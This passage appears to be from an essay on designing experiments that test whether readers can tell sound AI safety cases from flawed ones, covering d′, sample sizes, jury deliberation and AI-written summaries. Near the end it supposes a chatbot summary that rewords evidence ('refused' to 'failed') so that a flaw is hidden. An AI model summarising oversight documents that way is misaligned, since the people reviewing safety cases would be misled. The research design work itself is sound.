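Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 80% becomes 0.84. For version A, d′ is 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32. For version B, 30% becomes −0.52, so d′ is 0.52 + 0.52, which comes to 1.05 when calculated from the unrounded values. A reader who can't tell the documents apart scores 0.

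Researchers can use d′, but not the simple difference in points, to work out what would happen if readers became stricter without getting better at telling sound copies from flawed ones. If version A's readers accepted only 70% of the sound copies, as version B's readers do, they would still accept about 58% of the flawed ones. Version B's readers accept only 30% of the flawed copies, so greater strictness alone does not explain their advantage.

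Researchers who test readers only on flawed documents can easily mistake general suspicion for good judgement. Seabrooke and colleagues describe a reanalysis of earlier experiments on the headline game, which is meant to teach people to recognise misinformation. In all but two cases, the game made players more suspicious of all headlines without making them better at telling true from false. Putting a warning about possible errors on every safety case could have the same effect.

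A higher d′ doesn't guarantee more correct decisions. If only one document in ten is flawed, readers of version A decide correctly 75% of the time and readers of version B 70%, because version B's readers reject more sound documents. But version B does better if approving a flawed document does ten times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. Per 100 documents, version A's readers would then cause 88 units of harm (by rejecting 18 sound documents and approving seven flawed ones), and version B's readers would cause 57. Version B's readers could also apply a looser standard if they knew that flaws were rare. If they accepted 80% of sound documents, they would accept about 42% of flawed ones and be right 78% of the time.

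For comparison, Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages imply a d′ of about 0.43 (calculated here), so 1.05 would be an impressive result.

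The formula assumes that readers' impressions of sound and flawed documents vary by the same amount. Researchers can't test this assumption with a single yes-or-no answer, but they could also ask readers to rate how sound the document is from 1 to 7. They could then calculate how well readers tell sound copies from flawed ones at every level of strictness, as Seabrooke and colleagues did with ratings of headlines.

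### How many readers it takes

Suppose 70% of readers accept the flawed copy in the hard version, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 60% in the easy one. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the number of readers needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4] ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The figure 7.85 comes from the significance level and the chance of detection. By the same calculation, an experiment with 28 readers per group, each making one decision, could reliably detect only a fall from 70% to about 35%. Correll and colleagues had about that many readers per group.

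Even with 353 readers per group, the researchers could show only that people accept fewer flawed documents, which might again be because they are more suspicious of all documents. To show better judgement, the researchers have to compare the gap in acceptance rates between sound and flawed copies across the two versions, and all four groups add uncertainty. If 80% of readers accept the sound copy in both versions, detecting the same ten-point improvement takes about 600 readers per group, or 2,400 in total. Detecting an improvement as large as the one from version A to version B would take only about 70 per group.

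Researchers could recruit fewer people by giving each of them several documents. But a lenient reader tends to be lenient every time, so four decisions from one person provide less information than one decision from each of four people. A participant who has just read two flawed safety cases may also start to expect flaws, and so be more alert than an official who seldom reads one. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites evidence that the headline game's effects depended on the proportion of true and false items in the test.

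### Stakes, discussion and length

Participants risk at most a small bonus, while an official's mistake may injure people and end her career. Participants also spend much less time on the task. The two experiments in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* took mock jurors an average of about 14 and 8 minutes, while real jurors may sit for days or weeks. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* found that signs of a study's quality had no effect on judgements of guilt, but warns that this could be because nothing was at stake, nobody discussed the case and nobody argued the other side.

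It is unclear how much the result would change if readers discussed the report with each other. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* cites research in which at most 15% of jurors changed their minds during deliberation, which would make individual decisions a fair guide to group decisions. But in *Individual versus group decision making*, cross-examination that exposed the flaws in weak evidence made mock jurors more sensitive to the evidence's quality, partly by making their deliberations more productive. An experiment without discussion could therefore underestimate a good advocate's effect.

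Researchers could add a short cross-examination and a group discussion for some readers. The advocate conducting the cross-examination would have to attack the sound copies as hard as the flawed ones, or readers could tell them apart by how hard she attacked. This would be expensive, because if each jury's verdict counts as one result, each document would need 353 juries of six, or more than 2,100 people.

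The length of a real safety case is harder to reproduce in a test. A reader who finds the flaw in a five-line case might never reach it in a 200-page document. Researchers could give some participants the long document for a week and record which pages they open. This would show whether participants who missed the flaw never opened the relevant page or opened it and didn't notice the flaw.

### Readers who ask an AI for a summary

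Many readers will ask a chatbot to summarise the 200 pages and will judge the summary instead. A summary can hide a flaw without correcting it. If the chatbot shortens "the model refused 200 requests" to "the model failed in 200 tests", the evidence will seem to support the claim. A chatbot might instead point out the flaw.

The experiment could give some readers the document, some a fixed AI-written summary, and some a chatbot that they can question about the document. Before anyone reads the summaries, the researchers should check whether each one keeps the detail that reveals the flaw. Suppose half of the summaries of version B omit that detail, and their readers accept the flawed copy as often as the sound one, at 70%. If readers of the other summaries still accept the flawed copy 30% of the time, overall acceptance of flawed copies rises from 30% to 50%. Readers' ability to tell sound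 copies from flawed ones, measured by d′, falls from 1.05 to 0.52, even though the developer hasn't changed the document.

If the chatbot also recommends a decision, the researchers could ask some readers to make their own decision before they see the recommendation. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all from a task on which people alone were right only 51% of the time.

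Readers of version A would be in nearly that position. If half the copies were sound and half were flawed, they would be right 55% of the time, so a second reader could do little to settle a disagreement with the AI. Readers of version B would be right 70% of the time, so a second reader could help more.
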